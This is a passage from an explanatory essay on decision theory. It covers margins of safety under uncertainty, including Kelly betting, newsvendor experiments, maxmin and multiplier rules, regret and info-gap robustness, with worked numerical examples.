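Other models lead to different conclusions. In work by Tsur and Zemel that the 2007 version discusses, crossing a reversible threshold brings a one-off penalty. More uncertainty then always raises the risk of incurring the penalty, and so always calls for more caution. *Optimal management with potential regime shifts* (Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener, 2011) examines whether the possibility of a sudden change should make a manager of a natural resource more careful. For cases where the manager can influence the probability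 of the change, earlier studies had reached no clear answer if the change would destroy part of the stock. If it would instead alter how the resource grows, the answer is always to keep a larger stock. The effect of uncertainty on caution thus depends on what happens after the threshold is crossed and on how much control the manager has.

The best margin also depends on how bad the fall is. In the cliff example, the decision-maker who goes over ends up with nothing. If she also loses an extra 100, both the standard deviations and the best margins in the table double. The best margin then peaks at about 45, when the standard deviation is 60, and disappears only when the standard deviation reaches 160. If the extra loss is 900, the best margin at a standard deviation of 20 is about 49, compared with 22 when there is no extra loss.

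A similar point came up in the comments on a Pannell Discussions blog post, *Ecological thresholds, uncertainty and decision making*. The post argues that uncertainty about a threshold turns a cliff into a slope. If a manager knows that the threshold is at 0.5, stopping a variable from rising from 0.49 to 0.51 prevents a disaster that would otherwise be certain. If 0.5 is only her best guess, the same action may lower the probability of disaster by just 4 percentage points. A reader, Thomas Brinsmead, replied with the example of someone picking berries near a cliff in fog. Walking nearer to the edge gains the picker a few more berries, but falling off is fatal, so a sensible picker stays well back. Pannell then added risk aversion to a numerical example and found that the best intensity of management rose only from 0.75 to 0.80. Brinsmead answered that the benefits of management in this example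 were only about one and a half times its costs, and that the shift would be much larger if disaster cost ten times as much as preventing it. The numbers above support his answer, although the greater cost of disaster only makes Pannell's slope steeper and does not turn it back into a cliff.

Brinsmead also noted that the picker would gain a lot from finding out where the edge is. In the table, reducing the standard deviation from 20 to 10 raises the average payoff by 12 points. Reducing it from 80 to 40 raises the payoff by only 5, so a first round of research may seem disappointing even when a second would be well worth doing.

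The falling margin matters less in practice than it seems from the table, because the payoff changes slowly near its best value. A fixed margin of 22 comes within 3 points of the best average payoff in every row. But someone who takes no margin because she believes her error has a standard deviation of 80, when it is really 20, averages 50 instead of a possible 67. If she is unsure of the standard deviation, a moderate margin is safer, even though a very large standard deviation would justify no margin.

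### Losses that compound

A gambler who loses 20% of her money and then gains 20% has 96% of what she started with. Because gains and losses multiply, she can ruin herself by staking too much on bets that are all in her favor. In 1956 John Kelly proposed a rule for this problem, which is to stake the fraction of wealth that maximizes its long-run rate of growth. For a bet at even odds, with a win chance of p and a stake of f, the average growth per bet is

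g = p × ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − f)

The logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the growth from many bets can be added up. This expression is largest when f = 2p − 1. A gambler who thinks her chance of winning is 0.60 stakes 20% of her wealth, and if she is right, her wealth grows by about 2% per bet.

Many people who use the rule stake only a fixed fraction of what it recommends, which is called fractional Kelly. The table compares the full stake of 20% with a half stake of 10% for several true win chances.

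| True win chance | Growth per bet, staking 20% | Growth per bet, staking 10% | Best possible growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −2.0% | −0.5% | 0.0% |
| 0.55 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.60 | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 0.65 | 4.0% | 2.5% | 4.6% |

If her estimate is right, halving the stake keeps about three quarters of the growth. If the true chance is 0.55, the full stake earns her nothing over the long run, while half the stake earns the most possible. An overestimate of five percentage points, which is a small error in betting or investing, therefore wipes out all her growth at the full stake.

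If growth is all she wants, her best stake depends only on the win chance averaged over everything she believes, not on how uncertain she is about it. This is because, for a given stake, growth rises in a straight line with the true win chance, as the equal steps down each column show. Suppose she thinks that 0.55 and 0.65 are equally likely. Her average growth from staking 20% is then about 2%, the same as if she were certain of 0.60, and no other stake does better. Staking half as much is better only when the averaged win chance is below about 0.575.

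Estimation error matters earlier, when she uses data to estimate her chance of winning. Suppose the true chance is 0.60 and her method is unbiased, but it gives 0.50 half the time and 0.70 the other half. If she takes each estimate at face value, she stakes nothing half the time and 40% of her wealth the other half, and her wealth shrinks by about 0.1% per bet. If she halves every stake, it grows by about 1% per bet. An overestimate led her to stake far too much, while an underestimate of the same size only made her miss a bet.

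The Kelly rule treats an estimated probability as if it were the true one, so it does worse on new bets than on the data behind the estimate. Baker and McHale (2013), in *Optimal Betting Under Parameter Uncertainty*, show that shrinking the stakes improves results on new bets. They compare several ways of choosing how much to shrink, and their methods did better than the ordinary Kelly rule in a simulation and on tennis betting data. Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, extends the problem to races with many possible winners. He estimates the probabilities with a statistical model, and his simulations also show that errors in the estimates reduce returns.

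This is the argument for shrinkage again, applied to a stake instead of a price, and Morse shows the exact connection in a short derivation. If a gambler gives her own probability a weight of k and the probability implied by the bookmaker's odds a weight of 1 − k, then applies the Kelly rule to the blend, she stakes exactly k times what she would have staked on her own estimate alone. At even odds the bookmaker's probability is 0.50 (ignoring his profit margin), so a gambler who estimates 0.60 and trusts both sources equally arrives at 0.55 and stakes 10% of her bankroll instead of 20%. Half Kelly is therefore the same as full Kelly with an estimate moved halfway toward the market's. She has good reason to move her estimate, because she bets only when it is higher than the market's, which exposes her to the optimizer's curse.

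The forum post *Never Go Full Kelly* argues for smaller stakes partly because overconfidence reduces growth more than underconfidence does. This is true, but at even odds the difference is small. If the true chance of winning is 0.60, a gambler who believes it is 0.65 and stakes 30% grows their bankroll by 1.47% per bet, compared with 1.50% for one who believes it is 0.55 and stakes 10%. In the discussion that followed, the post's author agreed that the argument supports a reduction that varies with the gambler's uncertainty, rather than one constant fraction for every bet. A fixed half stake, like a flat discount on assets, doesn't adjust for that uncertainty.

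The economist Paul Samuelson objected to the goal of maximizing growth itself. People differ in how much they dislike risk, and a long series of bets does not remove that difference. Someone whose utility is minus one divided by her wealth is more averse to losses than a Kelly gambler. With a known win chance of 0.60, she should stake about 10% each time, whether she will bet once or a million times. At the other extreme, someone who wants only the highest average wealth should stake everything on every bet. After ten bets, she would have on average about six times her original money, but a more than 99% chance of having lost it all.

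Defenders of the Kelly rule reply that a gambler who follows it will almost certainly end up richer than one who always stakes some other fraction. With a known win chance of 0.60, she has about a 70% chance of being ahead of a gambler who stakes half the Kelly fraction after 100 bets, and about a 94% chance after 1,000. Samuelson accepted this result but denied that everyone should therefore want to follow the rule. The remaining 6% includes some very poor outcomes, and a person may reasonably give them more weight than they get in the growth rate. His objection seems right, and the reply persuades only those who want to maximize the growth rate. Even they may be uncomfortable with the losses along the way. The chance that the gambler's wealth will at some point fall to half its starting level can be close to one in two with full Kelly stakes, but is at most one in eight with half stakes.

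A half stake, like the buyer's discount, can thus come from doubt or from dislike of risk. A gambler who doubts her estimates should bet more as her estimates improve, but one who dislikes risk should stay near 10% even when she knows the odds exactly.

### How people respond to unequal losses

In principle, people could learn from practice to leave good margins, without using this mathematics. Experimenters have tested this by giving volunteers tasks in which the best margin is known.

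Schweitzer and Cachon asked 34 business students at Duke University to decide how many units of an imaginary product to order. A computer error spoiled one student's results, so they analyzed the other 33. Demand was equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 300. Each unit sold for 12 francs, an experimental currency, and leftovers were worthless. The students made 15 decisions with a unit cost of 3 francs and 15 with a unit cost of 9. The percentile rule gives an order of 225 units at the lower cost and 75 at the higher one. Before ordering, students could look up the probabilities and possible profits for any quantity, and after each round they learned the demand and their profit.

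The students ordered an average of 177 units of the cheap product and 134 of the expensive one. They moved from the mean of 150 in the right direction, but covered only about a third of the distance to the most profitable order for the cheap product and less than a quarter for the expensive one. Schweitzer and Cachon calculated that someone who placed these average orders would lose about 5% of the best expected profit on the cheap product and 61% on the expensive one. The second figure is so large partly because the expensive product offered little profit to begin with.

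General caution can't explain this pattern. Someone who disliked risk, or hated having leftovers, would order too little of both products, while someone who hated running out would order too much of both. The first results could be explained by a more complicated theory, in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Schweitzer and Cachon ran a second experiment with 44 students, all of whom had taken a course that covered the newsvendor problem and its solution. Some of them faced demand between 901 and 1,200, where a loss was impossible and the theory predicts orders that are too low for both products. These students ordered 1,093 when 1,125 was best and 1,022 when 975 was best, so their orders were still too close to the middle of the range.

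Two explanations remained. The students may have started from average demand and adjusted too little, or they may have wanted to keep the gap between their order and actual demand small, regardless of what it cost. Rudi and Drake list others from later work, including random error in ordering and a habit of moving orders toward the previous round's demand, though one study found evidence that random error can't be the whole explanation. In the first experiment, students repeated their previous order 64% of the time. When they changed it, they were more than twice as likely to move toward the last demand as away from it.

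The result has held up well. *Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"* (Davis and Flicker, 2023) describes a preregistered replication with 40 students at each of two universities.

| Group | Cheap product (best order 225) | Expensive product (best order 75) |
|---|---|---|
| Duke, original | 177 | 134 |
| Cornell | 196 | 131 |
| Texas at Dallas | 178 | 135 |

They also cite studies that found the same pull among professional purchasing managers and in experiments that lasted a hundred rounds. It is less clear whether experience can remove this pull. Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right* describes a more recent paper by Deck. According to that paper's title, experience minimizes the effect.

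People choose margins much better when they have to aim at a target. In 2003 the psychologists Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy asked volunteers to touch a green circle on a screen within a short time limit. A hit earned 100 points. A red circle of the same size, about 9 millimeters in radius, partly overlapped the green one, and touching it lost them either 100 or 500 points, depending on the condition. The distance between the centers also varied, from one radius to two. Nobody can point perfectly at speed, so the best plan is to aim off the green circle's center, away from the red circle. The right distance depends on the penalty, the overlap and how widely the volunteer's touches scatter. Volunteers shifted their aim as the conditions changed, and each earned between 92% and 107% of the expected score for the best aim. Figures above 100% are possible because luck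 affects the actual score.

Later experiments mostly agree. In *Risky visuomotor choices during rapid reaching in childhood*, adult volunteers' aim followed the best aim almost one for one across four conditions, with a slope of 0.97. In *Optimal Compensation for Changes in Task-Relevant Movement Variability*, Trommershäuser, Gepshtein and colleagues (2005) artificially increased volunteers' scatter and found that they compensated for it. But in a 2021 study, *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning*, most participants took more risk than was good for their scores.

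Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy (2008), in *Decision Making, Movement Planning, and Statistical Decision Theory*, contrast this success with people's poor choices in economic tasks that have the same mathematical structure. Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013), in *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*, show that a person could do well in the movement task with a partly wrong idea of her own errors, so the contrast may not mean that people know their errors when they move but not when they calculate. Their simulated volunteer in the 2003 experiment had the size of her scatter right but believed that her touches were spread evenly over a disc when they really followed a bell curve. Her aim was off by less than a millimeter on average, and she still earned 97% of the maximum.

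They then tested people's knowledge more directly. They trained 18 volunteers to hit targets on a screen, then showed them pairs of shapes, a circle and a rectangle, and asked which would be easier to hit. The volunteers knew they would later try to hit a few of their chosen shapes for money. Every volunteer's touches were more scattered vertically than horizontally, typically by a factor of 1.44, so an upright rectangle was easier to hit than a flat one of the same size. Yet eight of the 18 chose as if only the target's area mattered. The other ten mostly had a fair idea of how large their scatter was, but eight of them treated it as equal in all directions. The volunteers in the aiming experiments may therefore have done well largely because their mistakes made little difference in that task, just as a margin that is only roughly right does little harm in the cliff example.

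## Choosing by the worst plausible model

The seller in the last section didn't know how much demand varies, but she could average over the possibilities because she could say how likely each one was. A buyer who doesn't know whether the kind of asset she is buying is worth 100 or 80 on average may have no such probabilities. She can still work out how each action would do under each model and choose the one whose worst result is highest, so that her doubt about the model leads directly to a margin of safety.

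### The maxmin rule

Abraham Wald developed this kind of worst-case reasoning around 1950, for statisticians choosing between hypotheses. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule a foundation in axioms. They listed conditions on a person's choices and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if by the maxmin rule. With C for a set of models and E_p[u] for an action's expected utility under the model p,

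value of an action = min over p in C of E_p[u]

If m, the average of the true values, could be anything from 80 to 100, an asset with an estimate of E is worth (E + 80)/2 in the worst case, so the buyer pays 100 only if her estimate is at least 120. If m could be as low as 50, her estimate must be at least 150. At this price, Graham's one-third discount is the same as a maxmin rule for someone who thinks such assets might be worth half what she had assumed. She still needs this margin if she diversifies, because the same m applies to every asset she buys.

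Wald's set contains hypotheses that someone could state and check. Gilboa and Schmeidler instead derive the set from the person's own choices, and Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues point out that it has no formal connection to any information she has. A buyer who wants to defend her margin to someone else therefore needs Wald's version, because a set that only describes her taste gives nobody else a reason to adopt it.

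Much of the interest in maxmin comes from a thought experiment Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) gives a version in which an urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red and yellow in an unknown ratio. Each bet pays 10 if it wins.

| Winning colors | Chance of winning | Lowest expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
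| Black | 1/3 | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Black or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 3.33 |
| Red or yellow | 2/3 | 6.67 |

Ellsberg described an urn holding 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. He argued that a rational person may prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and also a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. No single set of probabilities can explain both choices, since the first implies that red is likelier than black and the second implies the reverse. Choosing the bet with the higher worst case explains both. In the worst case, red wins on 30 balls and black on none, while black or yellow wins on 60 and red or yellow on 30.

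### An opponent who has to pay

The maxmin rule has a hard edge. If the buyer's set stops at 80, a model with a mean of 80 decides her choice and a model with a mean of 79 has no effect at all. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, drawing on control theory, proposed a rule without this edge, which economists call the multiplier rule. It starts from a single model q and imagines an opponent who can replace q with any other distribution p, but who must pay the decision-maker λ for each unit of distance between the two:

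V = min over p of { E_p[u] + λ × R(p‖q) }

The distance R is relative entropy, the average under p of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each outcome o:

R(p‖q) = Σ p(o) × ln( p(o) / q(o) )

The distance is zero when p and q are the same, and it increases as the two become easier to tell apart in data. If q is a fair coin, the distance is 0.02 units when p is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and 0.37 units when p lands heads 90% of the time. If any outcome is possible under p but impossible under q, the distance is infinite.

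For a normally distributed payoff, the rule gives an explicit margin. Suppose that under q the payoff has a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. The opponent's best move is to slide the whole bell curve down by some amount d without changing its shape. The relative entropy of that move is d²/(2σ²), so the opponent picks d to minimize

μ − d + λ × d² / (2σ²)

The minimum is at d = σ²/λ. Putting this back into the expression gives

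V = μ − σ² / (2λ)

The decision-maker thus values the payoff at its mean minus a deduction, which is larger when the payoff is more spread out and when the penalty λ on distortion is smaller. Suppose one option has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 6. They are worth 10 − 2/λ and 12 − 18/λ, so both are worth 9.75 at λ = 8. The decision-maker prefers the safer option when λ is below 8 and the riskier one when it is above 8.

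At λ = 8, the opponent lowers the riskier option's mean by 4.5 points and the safer option's mean by 0.5. The larger deduction for the riskier option makes sense because, when payoffs vary a lot, it takes more data to notice that their average is lower than the model predicts.

The buyer's posterior variance is 200, so under the rule she pays 100 when her estimate is at least 100 + 200/λ. Graham's threshold of 150 corresponds to λ = 4. Exponential utility with a = 1/λ leads to exactly the same choices, so this is equivalent to the risk aversion of 0.25 in the first section.

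Under this rule, fear of a wrong model resembles a dislike of variance, even when she diversifies. If she divides her 100 among a hundred independent assets, the variance of her result falls to 2 and the deduction falls from 25 to 0.25. The opponent now incurs a penalty for distorting each of a hundred separate distributions, so lowering all of them together carries a large total penalty. A multiplier rule built around one model therefore gives little protection against an error that affects every asset at once, such as a wrong value of m.

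Worrying that the model is wrong does not always change the decision, either. In *Misspecification-Averse Estimation*, Andrews, Li and Shang (2026) consider a researcher who estimates an unknown quantity and whose loss is the square of her error. Her model might be wrong because the people in her trial differ from the population she cares about, or because early participants recruited their friends. If she uses the multiplier rule and puts no further limits on how the model may be wrong, the maximum-likelihood estimate (the value that makes her data most probable) is still the best choice in large samples. An overestimate and an underestimate of the same size give her the same loss, so she has no reason to lean either way. The buyer, by contrast, has a margin because a wrong model can hurt her only if she buys.

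### When every model is an approximation

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues combine the two rules. Their decision-maker has a set Q of structured models, which are models with some scientific or practical reasoning behind them, such as the existing climate models that a policymaker consults. She suspects that all of them are wrong. She therefore also considers unstructured models, which include every other probability distribution. These have no reasoning behind them and serve only as what the paper calls a "protective belt" around the structured ones. In the version that uses relative entropy, an action is worth

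V = min over p of { E_p[u] + λ × min over q in Q of R(p‖q) }

The opponent now faces a penalty based on the distance to the nearest structured model. The penalty is zero at any structured model and rises as the opponent moves away from all of them. The decision maker can calculate the result more simply by applying the multiplier rule to each structured model separately and taking the lowest value.

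Suppose the buyer's structured models are a mean of 100 and a mean of 80. Her threshold is then

E ≥ 120 + 200/λ

At λ = 10 she needs an estimate of 140. Of her 40-point margin, 20 points come from not knowing which model is better (ambiguity) and 20 from suspecting that neither is right (misspecification). If she buys a hundred such assets, the ambiguity part stays at 20, while the misspecification part falls to 0.2. A practical weakness of the criterion is that it protects a diversified buyer from an error common to all her assets only if she has already thought of that error and given it its own model.

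If λ is infinite, any distortion carries an infinite penalty, so the criterion becomes the maxmin rule over Q. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues conclude that maxmin suits someone who is averse to ambiguity but has no fear of misspecification. She doesn't know which model in Q to use, but trusts that one of them is right. They prove that, within their framework, anyone who always follows her models when they all agree must be using maxmin.

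Someone who fears misspecification may reject an option that is best under all her models. Suppose that, for the two options above, the riskier option's mean ranges from 11 to 13 across her structured models, while the safer option's mean is 10 under all of them. The riskier option is better under every model, and also under maxmin, by 11 to 10. At λ = 4, though, the riskier option is worth only 6.5 and the safer one 9.5. Learning which model fits best would remove her ambiguity but not this caution, because even the best model might be wrong.

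If all her models agree that one event is at least as likely as another, the relative-entropy version still has her bet on that event when both bets offer the same prize. The belt cannot protect her against an event to which every structured model gives zero probability. Relative entropy becomes infinite when p allows something that q rules out, so the opponent can never use such an event. If a buyer's models all rule out the loss of her legal title, she gets no protection against it, however low she sets λ.

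### The axiom that has to give way

The standard argument for expected utility relies on an axiom called independence. Suppose someone prefers option f to option g. She must still choose between them, but a coin toss will decide whether she gets the option she picks or a third thing, which is the same whichever option she picks. Independence requires that she still prefer f, since the third thing doesn't affect the comparison.

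Gilboa and Schmeidler require only that mixing two options with the same certain outcome not change how a person ranks them. This condition, certainty independence, lets her value a mixture of two uncertain options because each makes up for the other's weaknesses, which a certain outcome can't do. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues weaken the condition again. They require her ranking of the mixtures to stay the same when one certain outcome replaces another at the same odds, but allow it to change when the odds do.

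The two options with means of 10 and 12 show why. At λ = 4 they are worth 9.5 and 7.5, so she prefers the safer one. Now suppose she has only a one-in-four chance of receiving the option she picks, and otherwise gets nothing. The means and standard deviations shrink to a quarter, and the options are worth about 2.47 and 2.72. She now prefers the riskier one, which violates certainty independence. Her preference reverses because the opponent faces the same penalty per unit of distortion but can do less harm when less is at stake.

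The second weakening is also necessary. If a ranking never depends on the size of the stakes, its penalties must stay the same when multiplied by any positive number, and only zero and infinity do. The opponent could then choose each distribution either without penalty or not at all, which is the maxmin rule again. Anyone who insists on certainty independence therefore can't express a fear of misspecification in this framework. Awkwardly, λ also depends on the units of the payoffs, so someone who switches from dollars to cents has to multiply it by 100. Choosing λ in the first place is a harder problem.

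Another of their axioms, called caution, explains why the criterion uses the worst structured model and not an average. They give the decision-maker two rankings. One contains only the comparisons she is sure of, where an option does better under every structured model after allowing for misspecification. The other guides her choices and covers every pair of options. Caution requires her to take a certain option over an uncertain one whenever she isn't sure the uncertain one is better. Someone who finds this too timid can drop caution and average over the structured models instead. She can weight each model by the probability that it is the closest to the truth, though not by the probability that it is right, since she thinks none of them is.

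### Costs that every option shares

Suppose a storm would add a million dollars to the cost of every plan a company is considering. This gives its managers no reason to switch plans, but a worst-case rule can make them switch. In *Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster*, Sanabria (2026) studies this problem for companies and emergency services that must position vehicles before a disruption, and constructs a small example.

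In a storm, plan A costs 2 and plan B costs 1. Otherwise, A costs 1 and B costs 101. The highest possible cost is 2 for A and 101 for B, so a planner who considers every probability of a storm and uses the worst-case rule chooses A. Now suppose the storm adds 1,000 to the cost of either plan. The highest possible costs become 1,002 for A and 1,001 for B, so the planner switches to B. She saves 1 if there is a storm, but accepts an extra cost of 100 if there isn't. Any added storm cost above 99 causes the switch, and Sanabria shows that the resulting loss can be arbitrarily large in similar examples.

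The shared cost matters because it determines which state is the worst. Once it is large enough, the planner chooses as if the storm were certain. The reversal can't happen if the shared cost has the same average under every model she considers, or if one plan is best with or without it. The multiplier rule reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If q gives the storm a probability of one half, the planner still switches to B whenever λ is below about 200.

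Switching to B is sometimes sensible. If the company goes bankrupt when its costs exceed 1,001, only B keeps it solvent in a storm, and the 1-point saving matters because of the shared cost. But then the utility function should include the value of avoiding bankruptcy. If the numbers already measure everything the planner cares about, she has no good reason to give up 100 points in one state to gain 1 point in the other.

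### Regret and the list of options

Sanabria's solution is to judge each plan by its regret, which is how much worse it does than the best plan someone could have chosen knowing the probabilities but not whether the storm would come. The planner then chooses the plan whose highest regret, over all the probabilities she considers, is lowest. Any loss that all plans share cancels out. Plan A's highest regret is 1 and plan B's is 100, whether or not the storm adds a loss of 1,000 to both plans, so she chooses A in either case.

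Calculating regret also shows when no margin is needed. Sanabria finds that if there are finitely many plans and a single plan is best on past data, the as-if rule, which picks that plan, has no regret as long as the true probabilities are within a certain distance of the data. Similarly, if the buyer's estimate is 130, buying at 100 is right on average as long as m is at least 70, so whether m is 100 or 80 doesn't affect what she should do.

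But regret depends on which options are available. Suppose someone offers a third plan, C, that costs 850 in a storm and 500 otherwise.

| Plan | Cost in a storm | Cost otherwise | Highest regret without C | Highest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,002 | 1 | 1 | 152 |
| B | 1,001 | 101 | 100 | 151 |
| C | 850 | 500 | – | 499 |

The planner would never choose C, which has by far the highest regret. Yet its presence on the list makes her switch from A to B, because in a storm C would have cost about 150 less than either of them, and B falls short of C by one point less than A does. This is the same bad trade that regret was supposed to prevent, except that the cause is now an option she rejects rather than a shared cost. Maxmin avoids this problem because it values each plan independently of the others.

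Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, defends this kind of dependence. He argues that rational choice under ambiguity should aim at robustness rather than at avoiding ambiguity, and that robust choice inherently depends on context, so it may legitimately break the usual rules of consistency. This defense is reasonable when the planner learns from a new option how much she could have gained, but it is less convincing here, since she learns nothing about the storm from C and doesn't want it. Anyone who can influence the list, such as a supplier who prefers plan B, could also steer her decision by adding options for her to reject. She can reduce this risk by fixing the list before she compares regrets and leaving out plans she would never adopt.

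### Learning and changing one's mind

A maxmin buyer can be slow to learn. Suppose she considers means of 80 and 100, and then learns that the true values of fifty similar assets average exactly 100. With the usual standard deviation of 20, this result is about 70 billion times more likely under a mean of 100 than under a mean of 80. Someone with prior probabilities for the two models would now give almost no weight to a mean of 80. But maxmin attaches no weights to the models, and the data don't rule out a mean of 80, so she still requires an estimate of 120. She could discard models that fit the data badly enough, but then she needs a rule for when to discard them.

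New information can also reverse her choices. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), a revised version of their critique, Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue that this undermines the claim that Ellsberg's choices are rational. Suppose she prefers the bet on red or yellow, with a lowest expected payoff of 6.67, to the bet on black or yellow, with 3.33. Before she sees the ball, someone tells her that it isn't yellow. If she updates every model in her set, the chance of black is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of red is between 0 and 2/3. The lowest expected payoff is still 3.33 for the bet on black or yellow, but falls to 0 for the bet on red or yellow, so her preference reverses. She could have predicted this, because both bets would have won if the ball were yellow.

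Someone else can exploit the reversal. Suppose she starts with the bet on black or yellow and pays 1 to exchange it for the bet on red or yellow. If she then learns that the ball isn't yellow, she pays another 1 to change back, so she has paid 2 and holds the bet she started with. If the ball is yellow, she has paid 1 for nothing.

She can avoid this by sticking to her original plan, but then money she has already spent affects her choice. Suppose that before the draw she can buy an extra payment of 10 if the ball is yellow, and that she will bet on black or red only after learning that the ball isn't yellow. If she doesn't buy the extra payment, her plan is to bet on black. If she does, the plan with the better worst case is to bet on red. By the time she bets, the money is spent and yellow is no longer possible, so she faces the same choice in both cases but chooses differently. Her remaining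 option is to refuse information. If she knows that she will change her mind, she should pay up to 3.33 not to be told whether the ball is yellow.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people who make Ellsberg's choices are misapplying a habit that usually serves them well. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged them, so it is wise to refuse, but nobody has rigged the urn in an experiment. On this view, worst-case reasoning is right for a buyer who faces better-informed sellers but wrong for a person whose only problem is uncertainty about the world. Their argument leaves open what that person should believe instead, and they grant in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that Bayesian methods don't explain what makes beliefs reasonable or how people should form them.

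The objection applies to maxmin more than to the multiplier rule. Ellsberg's choices break the sure-thing principle, which requires that when two options pay the same in some event, the size of that payment must not affect the choice between them. Andrews and colleagues cite the economist Tomasz Strzalecki's result that obeying this principle distinguishes multiplier preferences from other rules of the same family. Someone who applies the multiplier rule to one model therefore avoids the reversals, though for the same reason she can't justify Ellsberg's choices. The reversals return when she takes the worst of several structured models. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues avoid them in their investment example by having the investor commit to a complete plan at the start. That suits a buyer who makes one purchase, or who fixes her discount in advance and keeps to it, but not one who has to reconsider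 as news arrives.

*Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani 2025) describes a decision-maker who faces the same choice many times and learns from the results without giving up caution. She has prior probabilities for her structured models and updates them in the usual way. She applies the multiplier rule to each model and averages the results. Her fear of misspecification, and with it her margin of safety, shrinks when her best model explains past results well and grows when it doesn't.

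Lanzani asks that, in the long run, such a rule earn at least the maxmin payoff even if all the models are wrong, and leave no regret if one of them is right. Ordinary expected utility can fail the first test, because someone who fully trusts a wrong model may keep earning less than a safe action would have guaranteed. A multiplier rule with a fixed λ can't pass both tests either. Within his framework, the only way to pass both is to adjust the fear that the models are wrong as a statistician would, by comparing how well the structured models and unrestricted alternatives fit the data. Someone who treats a few early misses as seriously as a long run of failures ends up with a form of maxmin, while someone who blames too many misses on chance ends up trusting the closest model completely.

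Even the statistician's level of caution may never stabilize. In one of Lanzani's applications, a central bank's models work well under a conservative monetary policy. As its officials gain confidence, they adopt a more aggressive policy. The models explain that policy badly, so the officials return to the conservative one.

This answers the complaint about learning better than the one about Ellsberg's choices, because Lanzani's decision-maker averages over her structured models, which makes her neutral toward ambiguity between them. The approach also assumes that the process generating the data stays the same and depends only on her current action. An investor who reduced the margin of safety as the record of Graham's old valuation method grew longer would have had the smallest margin just before the method failed.

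### A worst case that is too wide

The maxmin rule guarantees a minimum only if the true model is in the set being considered, which tempts people to make the set very large. LaValle (2020), in *Concerns Regarding the Nondeterministic Model*, describes a robot that uses sonar to measure its distance from a wall. Usually the error is small, but sometimes the sensor misses the echo and reports an infinite distance. If the designer wants a guarantee, she must allow for errors of any size. Every reading is then compatible with every distance, so the robot has to ignore its sensor.

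The same thing can happen to the buyer. Suppose she is sure that the true values average at least 80 but puts no upper limit on the size of her estimation errors. For any estimate, however high, her set includes a model in which the estimate is almost pure noise and the asset is worth barely more than 80. She will then refuse to pay 100 even after an estimate of 1,000, no matter how carefully it was made.

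LaValle also imagines a friend who offers a choice between a check for 1,000 euros and one euro in cash. The check has a small chance of bouncing, so a strict worst-case rule favors the euro, even if the friend is rich and reliable. The strict rule goes wrong because it ignores how probable each outcome is. Both milder rules give a better answer. If the chance of bouncing is at most 10%, maxmin values the check at 900 euros. If the model puts the chance at 1%, the multiplier rule favors the check as long as λ is above about 0.22. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, also warn that looking only at bad outcomes can lead to extreme policies that do poorly in normal times, but they reject the conclusion that uncertainty is always a reason to do nothing.

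LaValle's last criticism is that worst-case reasoning contains a hidden prior. For nearly any worst-case decision, some set of probabilities would lead to the same choice. Someone who takes the euro acts as if the check were almost certain to bounce, and a buyer who waits for an estimate of 150 acts as if such assets averaged 50. LaValle asks what the basis for these probabilities could be.

One reply is that nobody has to believe in them. Lanzani quotes an earlier paper by Hansen and others, in which the opponent's malevolence is "the maximizing player's tool for analyzing the fragility of alternative decision rules". An engineer who tests a bridge model in a simulated hurricane isn't predicting a hurricane. The multiplier rule also comes with a guarantee that requires no belief in the opponent. Since V is the lowest value of E_p[u] + λ × R(p‖q), every distribution p satisfies

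E_p[u] ≥ V − λ × R(p‖q)

Andrews and colleagues state the equivalent result for losses. Whatever the truth is, the action's expected payoff is at least V minus λ times the relative entropy between the truth and the model. For the riskier option at λ = 8, V is 9.75. If its true mean is 9 instead of 12, the relative entropy is 0.125 and the guarantee is 8.75, close to the true mean. If its true mean is −6, the relative entropy is 4.5 and the guarantee is only −26.25. The guarantee is therefore useful when the model is roughly right, but very weak when the model is far from the truth.

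## Choosing what is good enough over the widest range of errors

A maxmin buyer has to decide how wrong her models might be before she can work out her worst case. A buyer who uses robust satisficing instead starts with the result she needs and chooses the option that still delivers it over the widest range of errors.

The word "satisficing" comes from the economist Herbert Simon, who used it in the 1950s for a way of searching. A house hunter who satisfices sets a standard, views houses one at a time and buys the first that meets it. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out in *Tough enough?* that a robust satisficer compares all her options side by side, so robust satisficing is not a search method. She can also reject the philosopher Michael Slote's view that someone may sell her house for a good price even if she could get more with no extra effort. When options are equally robust, she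 can choose among them on other grounds, such as price.

### How large an error an option can bear

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed a formal version of this rule, info-gap decision theory. It measures an option's robustness by the largest error it can bear:

robustness = the largest h such that the worst result, with errors up to h, still meets the requirement

Suppose the model of value may be wrong by as much as h, and that in the worst case option A yields 12 − 4h and option B yields 10 − h. If the decision requires a value of at least R, A meets the requirement for errors up to (12 − R)/4, and B meets it for errors up to 10 − R.

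| Requirement | Error A can bear | Error B can bear | More robust option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1 | B |
| 9.5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | A |
| 11 | 0.25 | fails with no error | A |
| 12 | 0 | fails with no error | A |

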